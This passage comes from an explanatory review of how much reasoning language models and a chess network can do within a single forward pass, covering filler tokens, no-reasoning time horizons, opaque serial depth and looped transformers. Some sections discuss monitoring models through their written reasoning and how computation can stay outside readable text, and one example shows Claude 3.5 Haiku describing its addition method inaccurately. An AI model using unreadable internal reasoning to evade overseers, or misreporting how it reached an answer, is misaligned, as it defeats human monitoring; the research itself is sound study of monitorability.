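The same method can help explain why BT4 missed the queen's mate in one in the earlier example of tree search. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raises the probability of the queen's move from 28.8% to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn has almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues think the pawn makes the network give too much weight to defence.

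### Correct answers that the last layers discard

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, so that they could play chess with the output of every layer. They held a tournament between the layers, which earned the following ratings when each played the move it scored highest.

| Layers completed | Rating |
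|---|---|
| 1 | 609 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 12 | 1117 |
| 13 | 1356 |
| 14 | 1670 |
| 15 | 2268 |

About 70% of the rise comes in the last three layers. The earlier layers' ranking of the moves has almost nothing in common with the final ranking, so they are not just less certain versions of the final layer. In one puzzle with a mate in two, the network at first ranked a queen move highest. Later layers ranked captures highest, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and only the final output ranked the correct knight sacrifice first.

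Sometimes a middle layer finds the solution and a later layer drops it. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, using the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues except that the network's final answer had to be wrong. They also required the network to find the rest of the winning line when given the first move. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles and ends in checkmate in nearly half. In 68%, the network plays a quiet move instead.

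The look-ahead still worked. The destination square of the third move was still unusually important, the head in layer 12 still carried information back from it, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved. But the early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while the later layers put more weight on the safety of the network's own king.

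To test whether this preference was the cause, the researchers identified a change in the network's activity that would make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added that change near the end of the pass. This technique is called steering. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%.

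The steering result shows that a preference for safe play holds the network back on these puzzles, but steering may not have solved every recovered puzzle by restoring an answer the network had found and then lost. It also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the benefit probably comes from making the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices.

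The network probably gets the forgotten puzzles wrong because quiet moves are usually right and it applies this preference too widely. The training objective was not at fault. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, it devoted an average of 93% of its effort to the correct move, so the policy would have learned to play that move if such positions had come up in training. A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that the network failed to calculate the right one.

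### Two-step recall and addition in Claude

Language models are harder to study because, unlike in a chess puzzle, nobody can list the correct intermediate steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They broke its activity down into 30 million possible features, traced which features influenced which, and tested the resulting diagrams by changing features in the original model.

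In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram contained two routes to the answer. One was a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", which the model could have memorised. In the other, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activated "Austin". Both routes operate within the single pass that produces the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". According to Hanna and Ameisen, earlier work found similar circuits for such questions in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller open model from Google.

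The model added 36 and 59 by combining two results. One group of features gave an approximate sum, near 92. Another group, which worked something like a memorised table, gave the last digit, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Together these give 95. When the model was asked how it had found the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model generated that reply in a separate series of passes, and it did not describe what had happened in the first pass.

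The model also uses its small learned table of sums when the context calls for addition but contains no explicit sum. For example, the entry for 6 and 9 is active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Replacing the entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. Even in these examples, their diagrams leave out most of the computation. The examples therefore show that such mechanisms exist in this model, but they don't show how common the mechanisms are.

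### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In the best-known example, a model was given the line of poetry "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the ending changed. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word at the line break made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

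The chosen word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. Suppressing those features changed the wording.

This plan spans many passes. The pass at the line break picks out candidate words, and later passes can read them through attention to that position. No single pass has to work out the whole line, and the model needs no state beyond its text. Lindsey and colleagues found features for candidate words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some or the model does not always plan.

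Later work on open models has confirmed parts of this. *What's the plan?* (2026) identifies a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night" and at the line break when such a rhyme is due. Steering at the line break can change the rhyme. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature is active on the rhyming words but not at the line break, and steering there does not change the rhyme.

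*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compares models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break. That result alone would suggest that all three models plan the rhyme, but only Gemma 3 27B used the information. When Ma and Rui patched the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme, Gemma's second line switched to that rhyme up to 63% of the time. Five attention heads accounted for most of this effect. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the line break did almost nothing, while patching the last word of the first line worked well. These two models apparently get the rhyme from that word and don't use the information at the line break.

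Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen3 14B rhymes a second line with the first. Features that mark the approaching end of the second line make the model attend to the end of the first and retrieve the sound it has to match. The researchers also set a stricter test for planning, in which a representation of a future word must make the model write both that word and a context that suits it. In models with 8 and 14 billion weights, steering at the end of the first line often produced a new rhyme. But the rest of the new second line made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original line did, so they found no strong sign that the models had written the line to lead to it.

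The same model did pass the test over a distance of one word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" because features for "accountant" were already active. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. The model also chose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number it had to calculate. It might treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that kind of explanation is much less plausible for the calculated number. Models with fewer than two billion weights always chose "a".

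Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for rhyme plans in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and found none at the line break. Adding a rhyming word there usually made it the first word of the next line and did not change the rhyme. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Because these models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jacopin thinks the results limit where the Claude 3.5 Haiku finding applies but do not refute it.

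Size is not the only factor, because Llama 3.1 70B made no use of the line break and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B did. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. It always supplies the correct preceding words, so a model never has to continue a sentence it prepared badly. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure. If so, today's leading models, which have had much more of that training, may plan more than any model in these studies.

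### Is this pattern matching?

Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that the phrase "pattern matching" describes how language models are trained but explains almost nothing about how they work. Kelly uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a child who carries the 1 solve the same addition problem with different algorithms. Calling the model a pattern matcher does not show which algorithm it uses, or whether it has one.

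Kelly's examples include induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, they predict B. The rule does not depend on what A and B are, so a model can apply it to names it has never seen. Strengthening or weakening these heads makes a model better or worse at learning from examples in its context. Kelly accepts that such findings cover only fragments of a model, and that a list of circuits does not explain how the whole system behaves.

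However, the mechanisms researchers have found are short, run side by side, and are often tied to particular situations. The chess network uses different heads for different patterns of capture. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining an estimate with a table. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of one general method. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 uses different mechanisms for "an accountant" and for couplets, and describe its planning abilities as piecemeal. Cruz says the chess experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

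Much of the disagreement is over what "pattern matcher" means. If a pattern matcher finds the most similar stored example and copies its answer, these networks often do more than that, since such a system would have no Texas step to exchange for California. If the term covers any system with a fixed number of steps, a single pass is always a pattern matcher, but it can still carry out an algorithm. For example, the pairwise method for cup games of limited length is exact and fits into a fixed number of layers.

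Researchers don't yet know how far the mechanisms extend beyond familiar cases. Cruz suggests testing the chess network on unfamiliar positions and slightly altered rules. Researchers would have to repeat the patching experiments in the new setting rather than only measure playing strength, because in the forgotten puzzles look-ahead can work normally while other preferences lead to the wrong move.

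### Look-ahead that has to stop

Searching requires more than looking ahead. A network looks ahead if it represents a future step and that representation affects its present output. To search, it must also use the result of examining one sequence of steps to select what to examine next, abandon sequences that fail, and be able to continue until it finds an answer. The evidence for look-ahead in a single pass is strong, at least in difficult chess puzzles, but none of these experiments found search.

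A chess network is too small to represent every possible line of play separately. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 22 billion possible sequences of seven moves. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied passes 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers from one layer to the next, so it cannot keep even one number for each sequence. It must pick out a few promising lines, most likely by recognising familiar patterns, and look ahead along those. If so, the network uses both recognition and calculation in the same pass.

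Recognition may also help when the solution lies further ahead than the network can look. BT4's policy solved more than half of the mates in five, in which checkmate comes on the ninth move, counting both sides' moves. Either BT4 looks further ahead than the older network, or it often picks the right first move without representing the mate.

The fixed number of layers makes it hard for a network to recover from choosing a bad line. In the older network, an attention head in layer 12 of 15 carries information about the third move back to the first. If that line fails, only a few layers remain to try another. The recurrent networks that play Sokoban can erase a blocked route and use extra time to extend a different one.

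Leela's search program runs the network many times, which supplies the repetition that a single pass lacks. Sandmann and colleagues found that, given enough search, the full program solved the puzzles that the network had solved in an earlier layer but lost by the last one. It needed more search with the last layer's policy than with the policy from the layer before. On puzzles that the network's final output already solved, the last layer's policy made the search faster.

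## Language models made to answer without written reasoning

Written reasoning does for a language model roughly what the search program does for Leela. Researchers can remove the written reasoning too, by making the model answer immediately.

Researchers tell the model to give only the answer, and they limit the length or format of its reply. If the model normally reasons before replying, they also turn the reasoning off and check that the developer's system reports zero reasoning tokens. If the answer is a single token, the model has to produce it in one forward pass.

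Many tests that rule out written reasoning still allow the model more than one pass. A short program takes hundreds of passes to write, and by the last line the model can read all the lines above. Some tests also run over several turns. In addition, a model that saw a question in training may remember the answer. Extra passes and recall both make a single pass look more capable than it is. The unusual format can make it look less capable, because a model that learned to reason in writing may do badly when it has to answer immediately.

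### Which questions need written steps

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three models from 2024 with 7 to 32 billion weights. On most tests, direct answers were limited to 32 or 64 tokens, and answers with reasoning to 2,048. Reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). It added at most 5 points on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and school science. The models may have seen many of those questions in training, which would leave little for reasoning to improve.

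The table gives the accuracy of the largest model on GSM8K, by the number of calculations a problem needs.

| Calculations | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 98% |
| 2 to 3 | 54% | 95% |
| 4 to 6 | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more | 7% | 93% |

The last row covers only 14 problems. The model's direct answers were wrong on almost half of the one-step problems, so the number of steps was not the only difficulty. Memorised answers explain little of the pattern. When the names and numbers in the problems were changed, direct accuracy was only about 4 points lower on average, and reasoning helped about as much as it did on the originals.

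Kurtulush classes both sets of maths problems as P-complete. P-completeness describes how difficulty grows with problem size, but GSM8K problems typically have two to eight steps, which a deep enough network could carry out in one pass. The results therefore show where these particular models ran out of usable depth.

Written reasoning clearly hurt performance in only one case. The smallest model passed 74% of a set of programming tests when it wrote the code directly, but 46% when it reasoned first. With reasoning, the largest model improved from 62% to 85% on the same tests. Direct answers on these tests could run to 256 tokens, so the results do not show what a model can do in a single pass. Kurtulush does not explain why the smallest model did worse with reasoning.

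Written reasoning gives a model both more computation and a place to store intermediate results. These experiments cannot separate the two effects, but experiments that have the model process meaningless tokens instead can, because those tokens add only computation.

### Dots, counting and repeated questions

Suppose a tester puts 100 dots between a question and the place for its answer. The model now has 100 more positions at which to compute, but the number of layers still limits the longest chain of steps from question to answer. Written reasoning lengthens the chain because each token the model writes carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, which dots chosen in advance by the tester don't do.

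Extra positions can still help with work that splits into independent parts. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* describes how a model could use these positions to find the largest number that divides two others. Each position would test one possible divisor, and a later layer would pick the largest that divides both. Maths word problems are harder to split this way.

According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), two early commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, were equally accurate with and without such filler on common question-answering and maths tests. Newer models do benefit from it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with dots, counting or the alphabet as filler. The table gives their accuracy without filler and then with it.

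| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add another to it | 54% → 72% | not given |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

In one chain of equations, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model has to find 3da − 79 by computing 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Accuracy on these chains roughly doubled with dots as filler. With or without the dots, the logit lens showed earlier intermediate values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. The values appeared at the answer position without filler and were spread over many positions with dots. This suggests that the gain came from something other than added serial depth. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the place where the model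 wrote it.

The filler computation thus resembled an ordinary single pass with more positions to compute in. It is less clear why the extra positions should help so much with a chain of steps. The earlier post on filler tokens speculates that a model might use them to repeat an error-prone addition, which would make each step more reliable without adding any steps.

The models use what they compute at the dots. Brauer and colleagues copied the stored keys and values at those positions from one question's run into the run for another question that differed in a single fact. With 100 dots, the model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time. The researchers could also read intermediate values from the network's activity in 82 to 94% of cases, using a second language model to interpret the candidates. Someone who can inspect the network may therefore be able to see calculations that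 don't appear in the text.

Brauer and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Adding 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-step recall questions from 18% to 34%.

Filler before the question did not help in the tests by Brauer and colleagues, as expected, because the mask blocks information from a later question from reaching those positions. The mask also explains why asking a question twice helps. In 70 tests on seven models available in early 2025, repeating the whole prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 and significantly lowered it in none (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025, *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*).

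In one task, the model reads a list of 50 names and then a request for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21% of the time, and 97% of the time when the list and the request appeared twice. With one copy, the network processes the names before it reaches the request. Chen and colleagues relied on the same limitation for their lower bound. When the text is repeated, the network can use the first copy of the request while processing the second copy of the names. Repetition adds no layers, but it gives the existing layers better information. It made little difference when the models could reason in writing, probably because such reasoning often starts by restating the question.

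Leviathan and colleagues found no benefit from padding the prompt with full stops, even though DeepSeek V3 was among the models they tested. They used different tasks and a different prompt from Brauer and colleagues, who included five solved examples that contained filler. Leviathan and colleagues instead told the model to ignore the full stops.

### Measuring performance in human minutes

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by Ward, Gould and Woodruff in June 2026, uses the time a person would need as a common scale for comparing models over several years and on very different tasks. The study, called Think Fast, extends Greenblatt's work and covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks including maths, coding, factual knowledge and software tool use. Some benchmarks allow longer answers or several turns, so the results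 do not all come from a single pass.

For each model, the researchers fit a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^k)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, p is one half, so T is the model's 50% time horizon. For example, if T is 3 minutes and k is 0.5, the model should solve two thirds of 45-second tasks and one third of 12-minute tasks.

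The human times are for someone with a calculator, pencil and paper. They came from existing data for some benchmarks and from small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated them after seeing examples of measured times. The trend was roughly the same for the questions with measured times alone.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Since 2019, the horizon of leading models has doubled about every 373 days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had reported a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. Over three years, a horizon grows about 8-fold at the slower rate and about 65-fold at the faster one. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4, when most progress began to come from written reasoning.

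That explanation is plausible, but the figures alone don't establish it. The 95% interval for the slower doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes 182. METR also used a different kind of task, which may account for some of the difference.

The researchers added a second scale that does not depend on human times. They measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, used in any successful attempt out of eight. On this scale GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time is 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571. GPT-5.5 doesn't necessarily perform 1,500 steps in a pass, because written reasoning usually contains restatements and checks, as well as calculations that a network can do in parallel.

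Ward and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound on what models can do without visible reasoning, partly because the format is unfamiliar to reasoning models. They see a risk for developers who monitor models by reading the models' reasoning, but they don't claim that current models hide any reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra goes off the scale

If the trend up to April 2026 continued, the horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, appears to have passed that already. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition maths and estimated its horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. Some researchers believe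 that Astra is a looped transformer, which applies some of its layers several times before producing a token, so its results may not apply to ordinary feed-forward designs.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports Astra's results on 37 of the Think Fast benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, leaving too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%. For the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted slope k was only 0.28, so the success rate falls very slowly, from 80% at one minute to 56% at one hour, and reaches 50% only at two and a half hours. The 95% interval for that 50% point starts at 13 minutes and has no meaningful upper end.

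To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every one. The horizon fell to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour, and their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve about half of real tasks that take two to four hours. The upper end of the estimate depends on the assumption that Astra would fail the imaginary benchmarks. The lower end is better supported, because leaving out the benchmarks Astra had mastered, which probably biases the result downwards, still gave about nine minutes.

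A stricter standard of 80% success changes the picture. Astra's horizon is then only about one minute without the imaginary tasks and a minute and a half with them. Raw accuracy also avoids the problem of fitting a curve:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| Look-ups in a chain | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
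| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

Astra also solved 97% of a set of school maths problems like those the older models failed in Kurtulush's tests. There was less progress on KenKen, a number puzzle in which groups of squares must produce given results. Astra's 50% horizon on it was about 15 seconds of human time. People often solve KenKen and Sudoku by trying a number and erasing it if it leads to a contradiction. A pass with a fixed number of layers has little room for this trial and error, which may be why these puzzles remain hard.

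Filler also helped Astra on competition maths, where including the numbers from 1 to 500 raised its accuracy from 77% to about 89%. But on numerical questions about strategic scheming, including the numbers from 1 to 10 lowered its accuracy by 14 percentage points, so extra tokens can interfere with a model's answers.

### Chains of facts

Using unpublished questions reduces the risk that a model has memorized the answers. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of which require recalling several facts in a row, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with neither model using any reasoning tokens. One question asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. Astra answered it correctly in every run, while Sol never did.

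The longest question starts from the city where Einstein was born. The model has to find the longest river through it, the last national capital downstream on that river, and the inventor whose name the capital's airport bears, then count the letters in the inventor's surname. The answer is the element whose atomic number equals that count. Subramani also tested shorter versions that supply some of the early steps.

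| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so Astra almost certainly knows it. Yet supplying it tripled the success rate, which suggests that the length of the chain is itself an obstacle. The wording may also make the question harder. The first fact the model needs comes at the end, so the earlier positions cannot start on the chain, and every look-up has to fit into the layers that remain after the model reads the last few words.

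Subramani estimates that Astra can handle at most roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. A person who knew all the facts could answer these questions in under two minutes, so a half-hour horizon on competition maths is a poor guide to performance on tasks that are mainly a series of look-ups.

Both models also failed every attempt to decode a cipher after seeing one solved example. Each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet. For example, "oy" means "t" because o is the 15th letter, y is the 25th and t is the 20th. A solver who knows this rule can decode each pair separately, without a long chain of steps. The models may therefore have failed because they could not discover the rule, or because they struggled to work with single letters when their tokens usually contain several.

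### Chains of arithmetic

*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (Baert, 2026) uses a test that requires no factual knowledge. In this test, LatentMathBench, a model reads a long list of small calculations and gives only the final value of one variable. One example starts with a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3. The first line subtracts d from b, making b 6. The second sets d to a + 1, which is 9, and the third subtracts c from b, leaving 4. After 20 such lines, d is 9. Each line ends with a cue such as "b is now ...", which gives the model a place to work out the new value without writing it down.

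The longest chains Astra could handle at a 50% success rate were about four times as long as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times as long as those of GPT-4. The comparison covers only OpenAI's models because Anthropic's system blocked requests to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

These tasks have less serial depth than they have lines. In the 20-line example, a later line replaces the value of d before the model needs it, which makes much of the earlier work irrelevant. Only 11 lines affect the answer, and a network that identifies them can ignore the rest. The longest chain among those 11 lines has eight steps.

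Baert then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long single-variable calculation without doing all the steps. Some operations make certain results much more likely than others. For example, dividing one random digit from 1 to 9 by a second and rounding down gives 0 or 1 in 61 of the 81 possible cases. After such a division, the model can guess correctly even if it has lost track of all the earlier steps.

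Two revised versions make guessing harder. One uses only swaps, and the other uses addition, subtraction and xor, which compares two numbers in binary and gives 1 wherever their digits differ. All the models did worse on these versions, but Astra's horizon was still about three times that of the others. Baert considers the second version, when run with a single variable, the best test of purely serial calculation. Additions and subtractions alone would reduce to one sum, which a transformer can compute in parallel, but mixing them with xor prevents this shortcut.

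These gaps are surprising because OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A small difference in depth could be enough to explain the gap on swaps, which a network can combine in pairs. Mixed arithmetic has no similarly convenient way to combine steps, so greater depth should help less. But training may also teach a model to use fewer layers for each step, which could produce a threefold lead without any loop.

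## Language models with recurrence put back

GPT-6 Astra's lead on unwritten arithmetic could come from better training or from a loop inside the model. Counting layers cannot show which, because a looped model runs some of its layers several times and researchers disagree about what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that avoids both problems. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform between outputs that people can read.

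### Counting the steps

The measure treats a network as a circuit whose gates work on ordinary numbers instead of single bits. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller, or apply a simple function such as ReLU to one number. The number of steps is the number of gates on the longest path. Adding n numbers takes log2 n steps, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs.

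Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

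The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Width adds little to the depth, since the units in a layer work at the same time. With 1,000 units in each hidden layer, the sums would take 10 steps instead of 2, and the depth would rise only to 25.

A language model's opaque serial depth depends on which outputs we count as readable. In an ordinary transformer, every token counts as readable, so the depth is that of a single pass, however much the model writes. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text lengths, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 4,490 steps with 1 billion weights and 11,662 with 27 billion.

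These figures are only upper bounds. The definition refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, with a limit on size to exclude giant look-up tables, and nobody has a practical way to find that circuit. Any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, but a shallower one may exist. The researchers' automatic calculator, for instance, gave figures about 28% higher than their hand calculations because it missed some ways to merge steps. The bounds also don't show how much of the depth a model uses. Many of the 4,490 steps just add up numbers within a layer, so the total is not a count of reasoning steps.

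The measure is more informative about how depth grows. L is the number of layers, D the number of entries in each vector, and T the number of tokens. In an ordinary transformer, attention sums contributions from the whole text, which takes about log2 T steps in each layer. In a classic recurrent network, the state passes from token to token, so one chain of steps can run through the entire text. The table applies the growth formulas, without constant factors, to a model with 32 layers and vectors of 1,024 entries. The last row is for a model that feeds 100 internal results back to itself in place of words.

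| Design | Depth grows with | 1,024 tokens | About a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L(log2 T + log2 D) | 640 | 960 |
| Classic recurrent network | (L + T) log2 D | 10,560 | 10.5 million |
| Transformer with 100 unreadable thoughts | 100 · L(log2 T + log2 D) | 64,000 | 96,000 |

Making the text a thousand times longer increases the transformer's depth by half, but multiplies the recurrent network's depth by about a thousand. L, D and T set no limit on depth if a model can store vectors that people can't read, load them in a later conversation, process them further and store the results again.

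### Which outputs count as text

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test for readable outputs. The model must have learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, including prose, code and images. Its developers must not have added new kinds of output since then, or trained it to use the existing ones to encode something else. A model that learns to reason in invented symbols therefore fails the test, even if each symbol carries no more information than a word.

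The rule also counts tokens as readable even if ordinary training gradually turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want developers to be able to calculate the depth before training starts. A low depth therefore shows that long reasoning has to pass through the text, but people may not be able to understand that text.

Their circuits also use more powerful gates. One gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so it can multiply each by a fixed weight, add the products and apply ReLU in a single step. The Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights has 22 layers that attend only to recent text, which take 73 steps each, and 4 that attend to all the text, which take 79 steps each. Choosing the token takes another 32, for a total of 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same model was 4,490, so depths can be compared only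 when they are defined the same way.

No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps by this count. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. Running every layer twice doubles a model's depth immediately, whereas Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling would double it only every three or four years.

The step count can also mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, repeats a small normalising calculation, which adds 12,200 steps. Each repetition handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can hardly contribute to reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

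### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped transformer with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens. It has only eight distinct layers and works as follows:

1. Two layers turn the text into vectors.
2. A block of four layers combines these vectors with a state, which starts out as random numbers, and produces a new state.
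3. The same block runs again on the new state and the original vectors, as many times as the user chooses.
4. Two final layers turn the last state into a prediction of the next token.

With r loops, each token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, or 132 layers for 32 loops. The number of loops varied at random during training, so the model learned to work with different amounts of computation.

The researchers also trained a model without the loop, using the same number of weights and the same data, but for only 180 billion tokens. The table compares the two models on GSM8K, the school word problems mentioned earlier, and SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts.

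| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 180 billion | 2% | 73% |
| 32 loops | 180 billion | 10% | 81% |
| 32 loops | 800 billion | 42% | 94% |
| Same model, run with 1 loop | 800 billion | 0% | 47% |

The models wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K, so the internal loop helped in addition to the generation loop. But the looped model also did far more computation per token than its counterpart, and training it took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. A fairer comparison is therefore with OLMo 2 32B, an ordinary open model, after 800 billion tokens of training. The looped model scored slightly higher on GSM8K (35% against 32% with the same prompt format) but much lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (31% against 59%). This comparison is only rough because the training data differed.

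It does agree with a more controlled experiment that the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka describes in a September 2026 review of looped designs. With the number of weights held constant, repeating layers improved multi-step maths but barely changed the amount of memorised information. Looping gives a model more steps for using stored facts without adding room to store more.

A looped model can also use more computation on some tokens than on others. Geiping and colleagues had their model stop when another loop barely changed its prediction. The model averaged 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths. Because the number of steps varies with the input, a single token's computation moves some way from recognition towards deliberation under the working definition in the first section.

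Looping makes a model slower and increases its memory use. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that each loop has to wait for the one before, and that a standard implementation stores separate keys and values for each loop. A model that runs a block 32 times therefore needs 32 times as much cache for that block as a model that runs it once.

Later designs have used far fewer loops. Raschka's examples include Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro, which runs 48 layers four times. Nanbeige's developers found that a third run brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

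Estimates of how much computation looping saves vary widely. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. Raschka reports a much smaller saving from SMELT, a set of experiments that ran the middle half of a model's layers twice. The researchers narrowed the layers and adjusted the rest of the model to keep the computation per token, the number of weights and the cache about the same as in an ordinary transformer. They estimated that the looped version needed 6.8 to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. Because of these controls, SMELT is the better guide to the value of the loop itself.

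### Returning the last layer's result

The *full-bandwidth transformer* adds a loop from one token to the next. In Wang, Cai and colleagues' *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026), the next pass receives the chosen token together with the top layer's vector, known as the hidden state:

input = (W1 · h) × σ(W2 · e)

Here h is the previous hidden state, e is the vector for the chosen token, and W1 and W2 are learned matrices. The function σ turns each entry of W2 · e into a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the corresponding entry of W1 · h is kept. The token alone carries at most about 17 bits, while the hidden state's 1,536 entries, at 16 bits each, could carry more than 24,000 bits.

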